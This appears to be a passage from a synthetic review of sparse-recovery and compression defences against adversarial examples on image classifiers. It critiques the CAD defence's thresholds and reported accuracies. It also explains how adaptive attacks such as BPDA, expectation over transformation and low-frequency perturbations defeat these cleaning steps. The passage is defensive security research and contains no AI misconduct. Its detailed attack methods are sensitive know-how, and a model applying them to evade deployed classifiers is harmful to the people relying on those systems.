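| Basis pursuit | l-infinity | 1.12 | Length above 8, largest entry above 5 |

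For CoSaMP, CAD can replace the length test with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the residual is compared with residuals from clean images.

A routine that passes its check gains points, and one that fails loses some. If Sᵢ is the score of routine i so far, CAD picks it in the next round with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) · exp(σSᵢ) / (exp(σS₁) + … + exp(σS₄)) + γ/4.

The first term favours routines with high scores. The second gives every routine a minimum chance, so CAD keeps trying all of them. A success adds r/pᵢ to a routine's score, where r is a fixed reward, and a failure subtracts 1/(1 − pᵢ). CAD stops when one probability exceeds 0.8, when the residual's length is below 2, or after a set number of rounds. It then uses the routine with the highest score, or CoSaMP if no score is positive.

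On MNIST, where γ = 0.07, σ = 1.01 and r = 1.25, CAD hardly learns and in effect tries routines in random order until one passes. All four probabilities start at 1/4, so a success in the first round adds 1.25/0.25 = 5 points and raises that routine's probability to 0.93. This exceeds the threshold of 0.8, so CAD stops. On CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues set γ to 0.45, which limits every probability to 0.55 + 0.1125, or about 0.66. No probability can then reach 0.8, so CAD can stop only through one of the other two rules.

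### What the four routines compute

The four routines also differ less than they appear to. Because the DCT matrix is square and preserves length, CoSaMP reduces to a single step of plain compression, which keeps only the k largest coefficients of the attacked image. CoSaMP starts from a black picture, so the first residual is the attacked image itself. It finds the 2k largest coefficients of this residual, fits the image using only the corresponding DCT patterns, and keeps the k largest coefficients of the fit. Because the patterns are orthonormal, the fit copies the attacked image's coefficients, so the first round already gives the k largest and further rounds change nothing.

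The other three routines solve the l2 version of basis pursuit with different tolerances. Here that is equivalent to soft thresholding, which keeps the surviving coefficients in the same order of size. CAD then keeps the k largest, which are the same ones CoSaMP selects unless the threshold has removed some of them. Once the solver has converged, the routines differ only in how much they shrink the coefficients.

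This also means none of the routines looks for altered pixels, whereas Bafna and colleagues' algorithm does. Gupta and colleagues assume that an l0 attacker changes a few frequencies, but real l0 attacks change a few pixels.

The thresholds for the residual are hard to reconcile with pixel values between 0 and 1, the scale that Gupta and colleagues give. An entry above 5 would mean that the reconstruction missed a pixel by more than five times the range from black to white. The condition on length is also hard to meet, because the length of the residual left by compression is at most the length of the perturbation plus that of the clean image's tail. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported average lengths on MNIST of 4.8 for BIM perturbations with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 and about 3 for Carlini–Wagner l2 perturbations, both well short of the threshold of 8. On CIFAR-10 the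 threshold is 7 for each colour channel, while a budget of 8/255 per pixel can add at most about 1.

The order of the conditions also looks wrong. CAD associates the largest single-pixel errors with l-infinity attacks, but those attacks limit such errors. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues measured a largest change of 0.30 for BIM, an l-infinity attack, and about 0.7 for Carlini–Wagner l2.

Unless the residuals were on another scale, CAD should therefore treat nearly every attacked digit as clean and keep only its 80 largest coefficients. Gupta and colleagues do not report the accuracy of any routine on its own, so their results do not show whether choosing among the four helps.

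The equivalence with thresholding would also make CAD much faster. Gupta and colleagues say each CoSaMP round takes on the order of N² operations for N pixels, and they use a general convex solver for basis pursuit. For a colour image, they repeat the process for each of the three channels. One fast cosine transform followed by sorting takes on the order of N log N operations. For 784 pixels, N² is about 80 times N log N.

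### CAD's results

Gupta and colleagues trained their networks on compressed images and tested 1,000 attacked images per attack on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy, measured on 10,000 images, was 98.5% on MNIST and 84.4% on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the figures they list for compressive recovery against the same kind of attack.

| Images and attack | Limit | Attacked | CAD | Compressive recovery |
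|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign method | 0.3 | 1.2% | 93.9% | |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 0.3 | 0% | 99.75% | |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.3 | 0% | 99.7% | 74.7% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner l2 | smallest found | 1.5% | 86.5% | 92.4% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 20 pixels | 0% | 94.9% | |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 8/255 | 0% | 75.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 8/255 | 0% | 76.0% | |
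| CIFAR-10, BIM | 8/255 | 0% | 78.7% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner l2 | smallest found | 0.45% | 75.5% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 35 pixels | 12.4% | 71.6% | |

With 250 images and an accuracy near 76%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way. Most of the differences among the CIFAR-10 attacks fall within that margin, as does CAD's 3-point lead over compressive recovery under Carlini–Wagner l2, but its 29-point lead under BIM does not. On MNIST the margin is about 2 points, so CAD's lower accuracy than compressive recovery under the l2 attack is not just noise.

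The table leaves out the comparison under JSMA because it appears to rest on a mistake. Gupta and colleagues report 55.9% for compressive recovery under JSMA on MNIST, but in the 2019 paper that figure is for the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack. Their CIFAR-10 entry, 67.3%, is close to the 67.0% for basis pursuit under Carlini–Wagner l0 and may come from the same mistake.

Some of CAD's own percentages don't fit the stated sample sizes. An accuracy of 99.75% on 1,000 images would mean 997.5 correct answers. With 250 images, every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.4%, but three of the five CIFAR-10 figures are not. Two of those three, 75.33% and 78.66%, would fit a sample of 150.

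It is also odd that the MNIST network did better on images cleaned after a projected gradient descent attack (99.75%) than on unattacked images (98.45%). The gap is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The attacked sample may have contained only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and that the software had managed to attack. This would also explain why the fast gradient sign method left only 1.2% accuracy on MNIST, while Xu and colleagues found that the same method with the same budget fooled their network on just 46% of the images. If the sample was selected this way, the cleaned accuracies in the table are too high to compare directly with accuracy on an ordinary test set.

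All these results are for attacks computed on the classifier alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each.

### How much a simple blur restores

To judge how much of these gains to credit to sparse recovery, we need to know how much accuracy a simpler filter restores on the same attacks. Xu and colleagues provide such a comparison, although they designed their filters to detect attacks by comparing the network's output before and after filtering. Their median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 pixel window, and their bit-depth filter rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels. Neither filter uses a cosine transform or a recovery theorem, and Xu and colleagues did not retrain the network on filtered images.

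The network had correctly classified all 100 images before they were attacked, so full recovery would be 100%. To put compressive recovery on a similar scale, the last column divides its accuracy on cleaned images by its 84.9% accuracy on unattacked images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No filter | 16 levels | Median filter | Compressive recovery, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 98% (IHT), 79% (basis pursuit) |
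| Carlini–Wagner l2 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| DeepFool | 2% | 72% | 83% | 84% |
| BIM | 8% | 29% | 56% | 58% |

For the l2 and l-infinity attacks, accuracy after compressive recovery and after median filtering differs by at most two points. This close agreement is partly luck, because the networks and some of the attack settings were different, and the margin of error with 100 images is 7 to 10 points. Still, there is no sign that solving an optimisation problem restored more accuracy than the slight blur of a median filter, except that IHT did noticeably better against the l0 attack.

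The blur lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%, while rounding to 16 levels lowered it only to 93.1%.

On MNIST, the best simple filter depends on the attack. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised accuracy from 9% to 87% under BIM and from 0% to 83% under Carlini–Wagner l2, but did nothing against Carlini–Wagner l0, which turns pixels fully black or white. A 3-by-3 median filter restored accuracy to 67% under the l0 attack but only 14% under BIM. Compressive recovery was better than rounding against the l2 attack and worse against BIM. A defender who had to pick one simple filter without knowing the attack would therefore lose a lot of accuracy in the worst case. This is the best argument for a method like CAD, which tries to identify the attack first.

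Studies in this literature often test on small samples because the strongest attacks are slow. Xu and colleagues needed about six minutes to attack each CIFAR-10 image with Carlini–Wagner l0, compared with 0.2 seconds with BIM.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Both compressive recovery and the blur do well against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool but much less well against BIM, probably because the first two attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, while BIM keeps altering the image until it reaches its step limit or perturbation limit.

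Let m be the network's lead for the correct label, meaning its score for that label minus the next-highest score. Suppose that the perturbation reduces this lead by s and that cleaning leaves a share q of this effect. The attack succeeds if s is greater than m. If the cleaning step does no other damage, it restores the label when

q < m/s.

If the correct label leads by 1, a minimal attack might reduce that lead by 1.05, and removing 5% of the effect would be enough to restore the label. An attack with a large budget might reduce the lead by 5, and the cleaning step would then have to remove more than 80% of the effect. High restored accuracy under a minimal attack therefore shows only that the cleaning step disturbs the perturbation a little.

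The data of Xu and colleagues are evidence against the simpler explanation that BIM's perturbations are harder to remove because they are larger. They also tested Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack, which looks for the smallest l-infinity perturbation that works. On CIFAR-10 its perturbations were larger than BIM's, with an average length of 0.45 compared with 0.37 and a largest change of 0.012 compared with 0.008. Yet the median filter restored 84% of the images after the Carlini–Wagner attack and only 56% after BIM. On ImageNet the two kinds of perturbation had nearly the same length, but the filter restored 75% of the images after Carlini–Wagner and 28% after BIM.

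However, the Carlini–Wagner attacks made the network about 98% confident in the wrong label on CIFAR-10, slightly more than BIM did, so these images were not right at the boundary. The direction of the attack may also matter, because Xu and colleagues gave the Carlini–Wagner attacks a particular wrong label to reach, while BIM only had to increase the loss for the correct one. A perturbation that directly lowers the correct label's score may leave it well below the wrong label's score even after a blur.

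### Removing most of a full-budget perturbation

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested how much of a perturbation a cleaning step would have to remove. They subtracted part of the exactly known perturbation from each attacked image, which left the clean picture intact, an advantage no real cleaning step has. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-152, which classified 79% of them correctly without an attack.

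With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy to 11%. Removing a random half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and removing 80% raised accuracy only to 17%. Even with a budget of 1, removing 80% left accuracy almost 30 points below accuracy on clean images.

The formula above makes these results less surprising. If the network's scores respond roughly linearly, a random fifth of a perturbation of size 8 should do about as much harm as a complete perturbation of size 1.6. In the same tests, complete perturbations of size 1 and 2 left accuracies of 16% and 11%, so a perturbation of size 8 was several times larger than the attack needed. By contrast, accuracy hardly changed when Niu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean images.

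They also measured a standard JPEG filter at four budgets.

| Accuracy after JPEG | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.9% | 46.4% | 30.9% | 22.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |

Without JPEG filtering, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 0.5% or less at every perturbation budget, so the four attacks appeared almost equally successful. With filtering, accuracy ranged from 64% to 27%. Results for a cleaning step are therefore hard to interpret if the report gives only the accuracy before cleaning and omits the perturbation size.

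JPEG compression restored more accuracy after projected gradient descent than after the fast gradient sign method, although projected gradient descent is the stronger attack on an undefended network. Guo and colleagues had found the same with total variation minimisation. Niu and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method tends to produce larger distortions. More of the perturbation then remains after filtering.

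CAD's results differ from this pattern, with more accuracy restored under BIM than under Carlini–Wagner l2 on MNIST and about as much under both on CIFAR-10. BIM may have been a minimal attack in these tests too, if the attack software stopped as soon as the label changed or searched for the smallest budget that worked. Compression may also remove more of a BIM perturbation than the Dantzig selector with the pixel constraint does, since that constraint limits how far the defender can move any pixel.

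The frequencies of a perturbation matter as much as its size for sparse recovery. Niu and colleagues used wavelets to split perturbations from projected gradient descent into one low-frequency band and three bands of fine detail. With a budget of 8, removing only the low band raised accuracy to 2%, removing any one detail band left it at 0%, and removing the low band and two detail bands raised it to 70%. Removing all three detail bands but keeping the low band did not restore accuracy. A method that keeps mostly low-frequency cosines leaves the low-frequency part of the perturbation in the image, even if it removes the rest.

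## 2018 to 2020: Attacks aimed at the cleaning step as well

Nearly all the accuracy gains reported for sparse recovery were measured against non-adaptive attacks, so they show only that cleaning can disrupt perturbations not designed to survive it. An adaptive attacker can treat the cleaning step and the classifier as one larger network and optimise the perturbation through both.

Attacking the cleaning step as well as the classifier can change the result a great deal. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports tests of JPEG and two learned compression methods. Non-adaptive attacks hardly lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind any of the three. When the attacks passed gradients through the compression step, accuracy was much lower, though still better than with no defence.

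*Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers won't know about the cleaning step. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The designs of standard compression formats, the cosine transform and the recovery algorithms are all public.

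### Gradients through a cleaning step

By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended system is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image multiplied by the derivative of the cleaning step. That derivative may be zero, undefined, or randomly different on each run. A gradient-based attack then fails even if adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences accepted at one conference, all of which claimed robustness against fully informed attackers without a formal proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

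"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for attacking cleaning steps without a useful derivative. The attacker runs the real cleaning step to get the system's output, but uses the derivative of a simpler function when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This is a reasonable choice because a cleaning step is supposed to return an image close to the one it received.

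Suppose a cleaning step rounds every pixel to black or white. A pixel of brightness 0.45 becomes 0, and so does a slightly brighter one, so the true derivative is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if brightening the pixel also brightened the cleaned pixel. If the classifier's gradient favours a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps brightening it, and once it passes 0.5 the cleaned pixel jumps to 1. Each update is inaccurate, so the attack often needs more updates. Athalye and colleagues also tried using such an approximation to compute the output as well as the gradient, but this was much less effective or failed completely.

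For random cleaning steps, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If t is a randomly chosen transformation and f is the network's loss, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

so the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws t but not which t the defender will draw. The resulting perturbation works on most draws instead of one.

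### The test of total variation minimisation

Total variation minimisation makes attacks harder because it is random and ordinary neural network software provides no derivative for it. Guo, Rana and colleagues had not succeeded in attacking it with full knowledge, and they thought it particularly important that the attacker could not access the random choices.

Athalye and colleagues combined EOT, to handle the random pixels, with BPDA, to handle the optimisation. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, trying to make it give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than making it give just any wrong label. They limited the perturbation to about 1% of the image's length, the smallest limit that Guo, Rana and colleagues had considered.

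At this budget, the strongest of the five cleaning steps in the original study had kept accuracy above 60%, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that result using the same kind of attack as the study. Their adaptive attack lowered accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time. They also bypassed the simpler steps, using EOT alone against random cropping and BPDA alone against JPEG compression and against reducing the number of brightness levels.

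JPEG compression held up best when Shaham and colleagues ran a single-step version of BPDA. Athalye and colleagues ran the attack for 100 to 10,000 steps, until it converged.

### The test of the sparse Fourier defence

Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence was fully differentiable, although Bafna and colleagues, who proposed it, had called it non-differentiable. Tramèr's group only had to rewrite it in software that computes derivatives automatically.

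Each round of iterative hard thresholding performs subtractions and cosine transforms and selects the largest entries. While the selected positions stay the same, the output is a linear function of the input. The output can jump when two entries tie for the last place in the selection, but an attacker will rarely encounter an exact tie.

The row of 16 pixels with one raised pixel is a simple example. With k = t = 1, the algorithm's final estimate of the row's brightness is the average of the other fifteen pixels. The derivative of this estimate is 0 with respect to the raised pixel and 1/15 with respect to each of the others. An attacker can therefore use the gradient to find which pixel the algorithm excludes, and change a different one next. This is how a second raised pixel increased the brightness estimate to 1.6.

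Tramèr and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack, otherwise unmodified, on the cleaning step and the network together. The attack finds a perturbation by gradient descent, limited here to 500 steps, then returns the pixels that matter least to their original values and freezes them. It repeats this until it can no longer fool the network by changing the remaining pixels. The researchers accepted any wrong label, which made the attack about ten times faster than trying each wrong label in turn, although the slower version would have needed to change fewer pixels.

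The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 altered pixels, close to the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network. Because the two figures come from different networks, comparing them couldn't reveal a very small benefit from the repair. The comparison does rule out anything like the original result, in which the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 72.8% under the same attack run non-adaptively. The recovery theorem does not apply to these tests on digits, so the result does not contradict it.

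Tramèr and colleagues had already suspected that the original attacks were weak, because accuracy on MNIST stayed above 75% even with 55 altered pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown in 2019 that altering about 25 pixels can be enough to change which digit people see. Accuracy above 75% is still possible, because the 55 pixels that a particular attack alters may not change the digit people see.

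A defender could try to make the algorithm non-differentiable on purpose, for example by rounding its output. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to work out whether this would help. Earlier results suggest that it would not help much, because BPDA defeated a defence that rounds the input to a few brightness levels.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, including the sparse Fourier defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested with some adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Most of the thirteen had been tested this way, but often with an attack that had worked on an earlier defence and had not been adapted to the new one. All the developers who replied to Tramèr and colleagues agreed that the attacks on their defences worked.

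### What thresholding does to the gradient

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of the basis pursuit, Dantzig selector or CAD defences. Dhaliwal and Hambrook argue that their guarantees don't depend on how the attacker produces the noise, so they apply to any l0, l2 or l-infinity attack. This is correct, and includes adaptive attacks. But the guarantee against l2 attacks is weaker than the one for leaving the image alone, so it gives little indication of what an adaptive attack would do, and the formulas for the cleaning steps are more informative.

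Soft thresholding, which is what basis pursuit amounts to against l2 attacks, has a derivative of 1 for each surviving coefficient and 0 for each coefficient it sets to zero. The gradient of the defended system at the attacked image y is then

F⁻¹ D F ∇C(g(y)),

where ∇C is the gradient of the network's loss and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each surviving coefficient and a 0 for each of the others. To compute it, the attacker takes the network's gradient at the cleaned image, applies the cosine transform, deletes the entries that don't survive and transforms back.

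For example, soft thresholding at 0.1 turns the coefficients (1.3, −0.5, 0.05, 0.02) into (1.2, −0.4, 0, 0). If an attacker moves the second coefficient from −0.5 to −0.3, the cleaned value moves from −0.4 to −0.2, so cleaning removes none of the 0.2 change. If the attacker moves the third from 0.05 to 0.08, the cleaned value stays at 0.

In basis pursuit the threshold λ depends on the image, but this doesn't protect the survivors. If S coefficients survive, the formula for the threshold becomes

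λ² = (η² − sum of the squares of the cleared coefficients)/S.

The surviving coefficients don't appear on the right-hand side, so changing them doesn't move the threshold. Changing a cleared coefficient moves it slightly, which shifts all the surviving coefficients and gives the attacker a small additional influence.

An attacker can therefore find a perturbation using the cleaned image and add it to the original. Suppose a perturbation d contains only surviving cosines and changes the network's label for the cleaned image. Adding d to the original image then changes the whole system's label, as long as none of the surviving cosines falls below the threshold. Cleaning forces the attacker to use the surviving cosines, but it does not shrink a perturbation made of them. The same is true of hard thresholding and of CAD's default routine, which keeps the k largest coefficients.

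The Dantzig selector with the added pixel constraint has no such formula. For a gradient attack, the attacker only needs to know how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and so does not have to invert the linear program to find which input leads to a desired output. The solution of a linear program changes linearly with the data except where the set of binding constraints changes. The attacker could also use BPDA with the identity, since the pixel constraint keeps every cleaned pixel within η₁ of the attacked one.

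If the identity is too crude a substitute for the cleaning step, an attacker can use a better one. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports attacks on compression defences that trained a network to imitate the cleaning step and used that network's derivative. These attacks and those using direct gradients were the two most effective types the paper evaluated, ahead of the identity. A defence that has withstood only the identity version of BPDA may therefore still be weak.

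### Random starts and random routines

The defenders' other main reply is to add randomness. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of the sparse Fourier defence, one reviewer asked whether it was a weakness that the algorithm always returned the same output for the same image. Bafna and colleagues suggested random starting points for their algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues later suggested the same for CAD.

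When iterative hard thresholding converges well, the starting point hardly affects its output. If the output did vary with the starting point, an attacker could average the gradient over many random starts.

In CAD, the starting point makes no difference after the second round. If its default routine, CoSaMP, misses any of the k largest coefficients of the attacked image in the first round, those coefficients remain in the residual and the second round adds them. CAD's other routines each have a single best solution, which a solver reaches from any starting point if it runs long enough.

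Gupta and colleagues also argue that CAD is hard to reverse engineer because it chooses its routines at random. But it has only four routines, so an attacker can compute the gradient for each and average them without sampling. The routines differ only in how much they shrink the coefficients, so a perturbation that fools the system under one should usually fool it under the others.

Evidence from other defences supports this. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that rescales each image to a random size and pads it at a random position, with more than 12,000 possible combinations. Its designers had said that an attack over a larger set of these combinations was computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Using expectation over transformation (EOT), Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031, even though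 they counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the wrong label in all ten runs.

Cornelius (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested a defence that combines randomised JPEG compression with several networks. An attacker who knew the full defence and used projected gradient descent produced the chosen wrong label 64.3% of the time when the defender retrained existing networks, and 48.9% of the time when the defender trained them from scratch. Some of the remaining images may have received a different wrong label, so these figures may understate how often the defence failed.

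Randomness makes an attack slower, but Athalye and colleagues argue that this should not count as robustness. They consider two defences equally robust if they fail equally often, even if one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one.

### CAD's checks for masked gradients

Gupta and colleagues reported two checks for obfuscated gradients. They call their attacks white-box, but they mean only that the attacker knows the classifier.

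For the first check, Gupta and colleagues compared the fast gradient sign method with projected gradient descent on 15 images for which the software had found a perturbation. An iterative attack should be stronger than a single-step one, and Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result as a warning sign. Gupta and colleagues found a lower loss under projected gradient descent on every image and took this as confirmation that the iterative attack was stronger. But an attacker tries to raise the loss for the correct label, so if they measured that loss, the lower values mean that the iterative attack was weaker. Their accuracy on MNIST also suggests this, as it was 93.9% after the single-step attack and 99.75% after the iterative one.

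The comparison measures how well perturbations made for the undefended network survive cleaning. Because the attacks never used CAD's gradients, it can't establish whether CAD masks them.

The second check removed the limit on the perturbation's size, and both attacks then fooled the system on every image. Any working attack should do this, because without a limit it can replace the whole image. Passing the check is therefore necessary, but it gives little information about small perturbations. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as attacks without gradient access doing better than attacks with it, or random search finding adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They add that their list may not cover every case.

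CAD's 99.75% accuracy under projected gradient descent can't be its robust accuracy, because its clean accuracy was 98.45%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same set of images. The first check used only images that the software had attacked successfully, which makes it more likely that the accuracy test selected its images in a similar way.

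The attacks also seem to have stopped early. Before cleaning, the network got every image wrong under projected gradient descent, but its average loss was only 1.02. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the network typically gave the correct label a probability of about 36%. A full-strength attack with a budget of 0.3 would normally push that probability close to zero, so these images were probably just past the boundary between two labels.

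Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack had a higher average loss, 2.21, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. CAD also restored the least accuracy after this attack, 86.5%.

### Perturbations made of low frequencies

An attacker can also get past a cleaning step without knowing exactly how it works. Most filters and sparse recovery methods keep mainly low frequencies, so a perturbation made only of low frequencies has a good chance of surviving whichever one is used.

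Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested whether adversarial perturbations can be built from low frequencies alone. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet but let it change only the DCT coefficients below a certain frequency. At each step they transformed the gradient and deleted its high-frequency entries. Backpropagating through soft thresholding deletes entries in the same way, except that the positions it keeps vary from image to image. The perturbation lengths in this table are calculated from the average squared changes they report.

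| Share of coefficients the attack may change | Number of coefficients | Success rate | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1/64 | 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 1/256 | 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 1/1,024 | 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

With only 1/64 of the coefficients available, the attack still succeeded every time, and its perturbations were only 1.6 times as long.

This is much less protection than random weights would give. For a linear classifier with random weights, limiting an l2 attacker to a share s of the coefficients multiplies the damage by √s, so the attacker would need a perturbation √64 = 8 times as long. The observed factor of 1.6 means the network was far more sensitive to low frequencies than to the average pattern. Marzi and colleagues assumed random weights when they analyzed sparsifying front ends, so their analysis may greatly overestimate the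 protection for a trained network.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also attacked cleaning steps directly, using only the labels that the defended system returned, so the attacker didn't need to know which cleaning step was in use. They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The attack uses no gradients, so a cleaning step can't stop it just by being non-differentiable. With ordinary random noise, it made no progress against JPEG or rounding to 3 bits per colour. With low-frequency noise, it reduced the average length of the perturbation to about 12 after 30,000 queries. That is nearly four times the length in the gradient attack above, but still only about 0.03 per pixel.

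Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether such attacks work well because they use low frequencies or because they search fewer dimensions. They varied which frequencies the perturbation could contain and tested it on the best defences from a 2017 competition. The attack improved only when it kept the low frequencies. Defended models based on adversarial training were about as vulnerable to these low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. However, people could see the perturbations at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel.

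Gupta and colleagues cite these two studies as a reason for developing CAD. They say it can counter low-frequency perturbations because it models the attack in the frequency domain. But the DCT only changes the coordinates used to describe a perturbation, so modeling the attack this way gives the algorithm no new information. Gupta and colleagues did not test CAD against low-frequency attacks because, they say, MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a diverse range of frequencies. On MNIST, though, CAD keeps 80 of 784 coefficients, and an attack limited to those 80 would still be a meaningful test.

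## 2020 to 2026: From fixed transforms to learned models of images

An adaptive attacker can hide a perturbation in the cosines that a cleaning step keeps, so some researchers turned to coarser codes that stay the same when the kept coefficients change slightly. Others looked for a better way to describe images than as a sum of a few fixed cosines.

### Sparse codes reduced to signs

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, did both for CIFAR-10. They cut each 32-by-32 colour image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each a list of 48 numbers. From clean images they learned a dictionary of 500 patterns, called atoms, each scaled to unit length. The algorithm alternates between using the usual l1 penalty to find a sparse combination of atoms for every patch and adjusting the atoms to improve the fit. Because there are about ten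 times as many atoms as numbers in a patch, most patches correlate strongly with a few atoms and weakly with the rest.

To encode a patch x, the front end computes its correlation d·x with every atom d, keeps the 15 largest in absolute value and sets the other 485 to zero. It then replaces each surviving correlation with its sign, multiplied by a fixed weight for that atom, provided that

|d·x| ≥ 3ε‖d‖₁.

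Correlations below this threshold become zero. Here ε is the l-infinity budget that the defender prepares for, 8/255.

Keeping only 15 atoms limits the patterns an attacker can use, as in the earlier defences, and taking signs limits what the attacker can do with those 15. If the threshold is 0.3 and an attacker moves a correlation from −0.5 to −0.4, hard thresholding would pass on the whole change, but here both values become −1. An attacker with budget ε can move a correlation by at most ε‖d‖₁, and the threshold is three times that. Only correlations with magnitudes between 2ε‖d‖₁ and 4ε‖d‖₁ can therefore cross the threshold, and none can go from +1 to −1. The attacker can also try to change which 15 correlations are largest.

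Dividing the threshold by ‖d‖₁ gives the level that a signed, weighted average of the patch's values must reach, which is 3ε, or about 0.094 on the scale from 0 to 1. Faint texture falls below this level, so the front end discards it whether or not an attacker put it there.

The code is too coarse to reconstruct the image accurately. A small convolutional network, the decoder, turns it into an array of the original size. Bakiskan and colleagues train the decoder together with the classifier, on clean images only, to produce correct labels. Their defence therefore relies on the same sparsity as earlier ones but does not recover the clean image.

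### How much of the protection survived adaptive attacks

An earlier version, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), kept 50 atoms per patch, dropped each one at random with probability 0.95, and averaged the predictions over ten runs. The researchers attacked it with projected gradient descent, averaging gradients over the random draws and replacing the sign step with a smooth function. Accuracy under this attack was 61.28%.

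They then found a much better attack. They trained a second decoder to reproduce the picture from the code, and computed gradients as if the encoder and this decoder together returned their input unchanged. The resulting perturbations lowered the real system's accuracy to 39.53%. The table shows both attacks on the full defence and on versions with one part removed.

| Version | Clean | Gradient attack | Attack through the second decoder |
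|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholds and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without selecting the largest 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Thresholds and signs add less than two points of accuracy if we take the lower of the two attack figures in each row, compared with 23 points under the gradient attack alone. Most of their apparent benefit came from disrupting the attacker's gradients. This is even clearer in the version without random dropping, where the gradient attack hardly changed accuracy but the other attack cut it by more than half. Selecting the largest correlations adds about 16 points, again using the lower figures, although removing that step also lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

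The 2021 version has no randomness. Bakiskan and colleagues again used a smooth substitute for the sign step, and passed gradients through the 30 largest correlations instead of 15 so that the attack could account for atoms just outside the selection. The number of random starting points mattered most. Ten starts left 46.89% accuracy and 100 starts left 38.43%, while a single start with 1,000 steps left 57.13%. There is no sign in these figures that accuracy had stopped falling at 100 starts. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had also found that random starts made attacks on their front end more effective.

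The next table gives the results under the strongest settings. An l1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. The adversarially trained network had the same architecture and was trained only against l-infinity attacks.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 42.03% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
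| Sparse coding front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

Bakiskan and colleagues attribute the front end's performance across attack types to its code, because any attack can do little more than switch the code's entries between zero and non-zero. But the higher l2 figure may also partly reflect a smaller attack. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, an l2 budget of 0.6 changes each by 0.011, about a third of 8/255.

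The gradient-free boundary attack needed perturbations averaging 3.04 in length against the front end and 0.88 against the adversarially trained network. The higher figure probably reflects the attack's difficulty with a function that changes in jumps, since the l-infinity attack had already caused 63% of the images to be misclassified with perturbations no longer than 1.74. They give no figure on the new version for the second-decoder attack, which had been the most damaging one a year earlier.

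### How far a sparse code can move

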